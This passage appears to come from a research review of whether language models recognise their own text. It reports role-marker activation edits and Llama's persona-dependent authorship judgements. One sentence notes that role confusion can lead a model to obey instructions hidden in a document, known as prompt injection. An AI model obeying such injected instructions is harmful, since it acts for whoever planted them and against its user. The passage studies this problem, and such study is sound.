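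They then asked each model whether the model, the user or the system had written the message. Qwen3.8-27B answered "you", meaning itself, with a probability of 0.77 for the assistant messages and at most 0.07 for the others. Seven models separated the roles clearly enough to count as recognising "their own" messages, and all seven had the mark. If the two properties were unrelated, this would happen only 0.4% of the time.

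Editing the mark changed the models' answers. In six of the models, one of them tested in two modes, the researchers replaced the activations for an assistant message with those for the user version along only eight directions in each layer. The rate of "you" answers fell to 0.07 or less in every case. The opposite edit made the models claim user messages as their own, though with eight directions the effect ranged from slight to complete.

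The mark also affected behaviour when nobody asked about authorship. In a number-guessing game, the writer of one message said they had chosen the secret number. The model was supposed to wait for a guess if that message was in the assistant's turn, and to make a guess if it was in the user's turn. Several models could play correctly, and editing the mark shifted them towards the role that matched the edit.

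This is good evidence that some models have an internal mark for the assistant's role and use it. But the models had not written any of the texts. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and define a model's "own" message as one that the conversation assigns to it. By that definition, a model succeeds when it claims a text that somebody else wrote and fails when it correctly denies having written it. The seven successes and the other 18 models' failures therefore measure how models read roles and leave open whether they can recognise text they wrote.

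The label can also act through small formatting details. Qwen3.8-27B's template adds an empty reasoning block to assistant messages. With reasoning off, removing this block lowered the model's probability of claiming those messages from 0.79 to 0.10. With reasoning on, the model still claimed 63% of them after the block was removed.

A role mark can't account for the entropy results, because Llama was more confident on its own answers even when they appeared in a user's turn. For Llama at least, the role and the text have separate effects. The two can conflict when someone else writes into the assistant's turn, since the text is then labelled as the model's but may not resemble its writing. A model that confuses roles may also obey instructions hidden in a document as if its user had given them, an attack known as *prompt injection*.

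### Llama disowns what it wrote as a pirate

G.'s study varied the text's origin and kept its role fixed. The default assistant judged one-sentence news summaries that all appeared inside a user's message, so it couldn't use the role label to tell them apart. Some of the summaries came from the same Llama weights, instructed to write as a character.

| Writer of the summary | Same weights as the judge? | Probability of "Me" |
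|---|---|---|
| Llama as the default assistant | yes | 0.85 to 0.88 |
| Llama as a librarian | yes | 0.89 |
| Llama as a pirate | yes | 0.05 |
| The base version of Llama | no | about as high as for its own |
| A person | no | near 0 |

If a text is a model's own when the same weights produced it, Llama was badly wrong about the pirate and also wrong about the base version. If the same character must have written it, Llama was right to disown the pirate, but its claim to the librarian needs explaining. Llama's answers best fit a third definition, that a text is the model's own if the assistant might well have written it. Llama can therefore separate its summaries from people's without tracking which weights produced a text.

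When G. told Llama to judge as a pirate, it readily claimed pirate text as its own. Across 22 characters, the average probability that Llama claimed text written in the character it was playing was 0.78, and it claimed each character's text most often when playing that character. But the judgements were not symmetrical. As a pirate, Llama claimed the dragon's summaries with a probability of 0.97, while as a dragon it claimed the pirate's with a probability of 0.30.

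To explain this, G. suggests that when Llama plays a distinctive character, it uses the default assistant as the alternative, Q, in the likelihood ratio. Llama playing a pirate would therefore attribute to itself any text that is more predictable for the pirate than for the assistant. The dragon's summaries would pass that test, since they sound much more like a pirate than like an assistant.

The evidence for this is a pattern of correlations in one model. G. tested how well different reference characters predicted the claims, using entropy as a stand-in for likelihood. For seven of the eight most distinctive characters, the assistant was among the best three of 23 candidates. G. did not find the circuit that would carry out the comparison. When the assistant itself was judging, no candidate, including the base model, worked well as the alternative. The account therefore explains how a pirate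 character might disown the assistant's writing better than how the assistant recognises its own.
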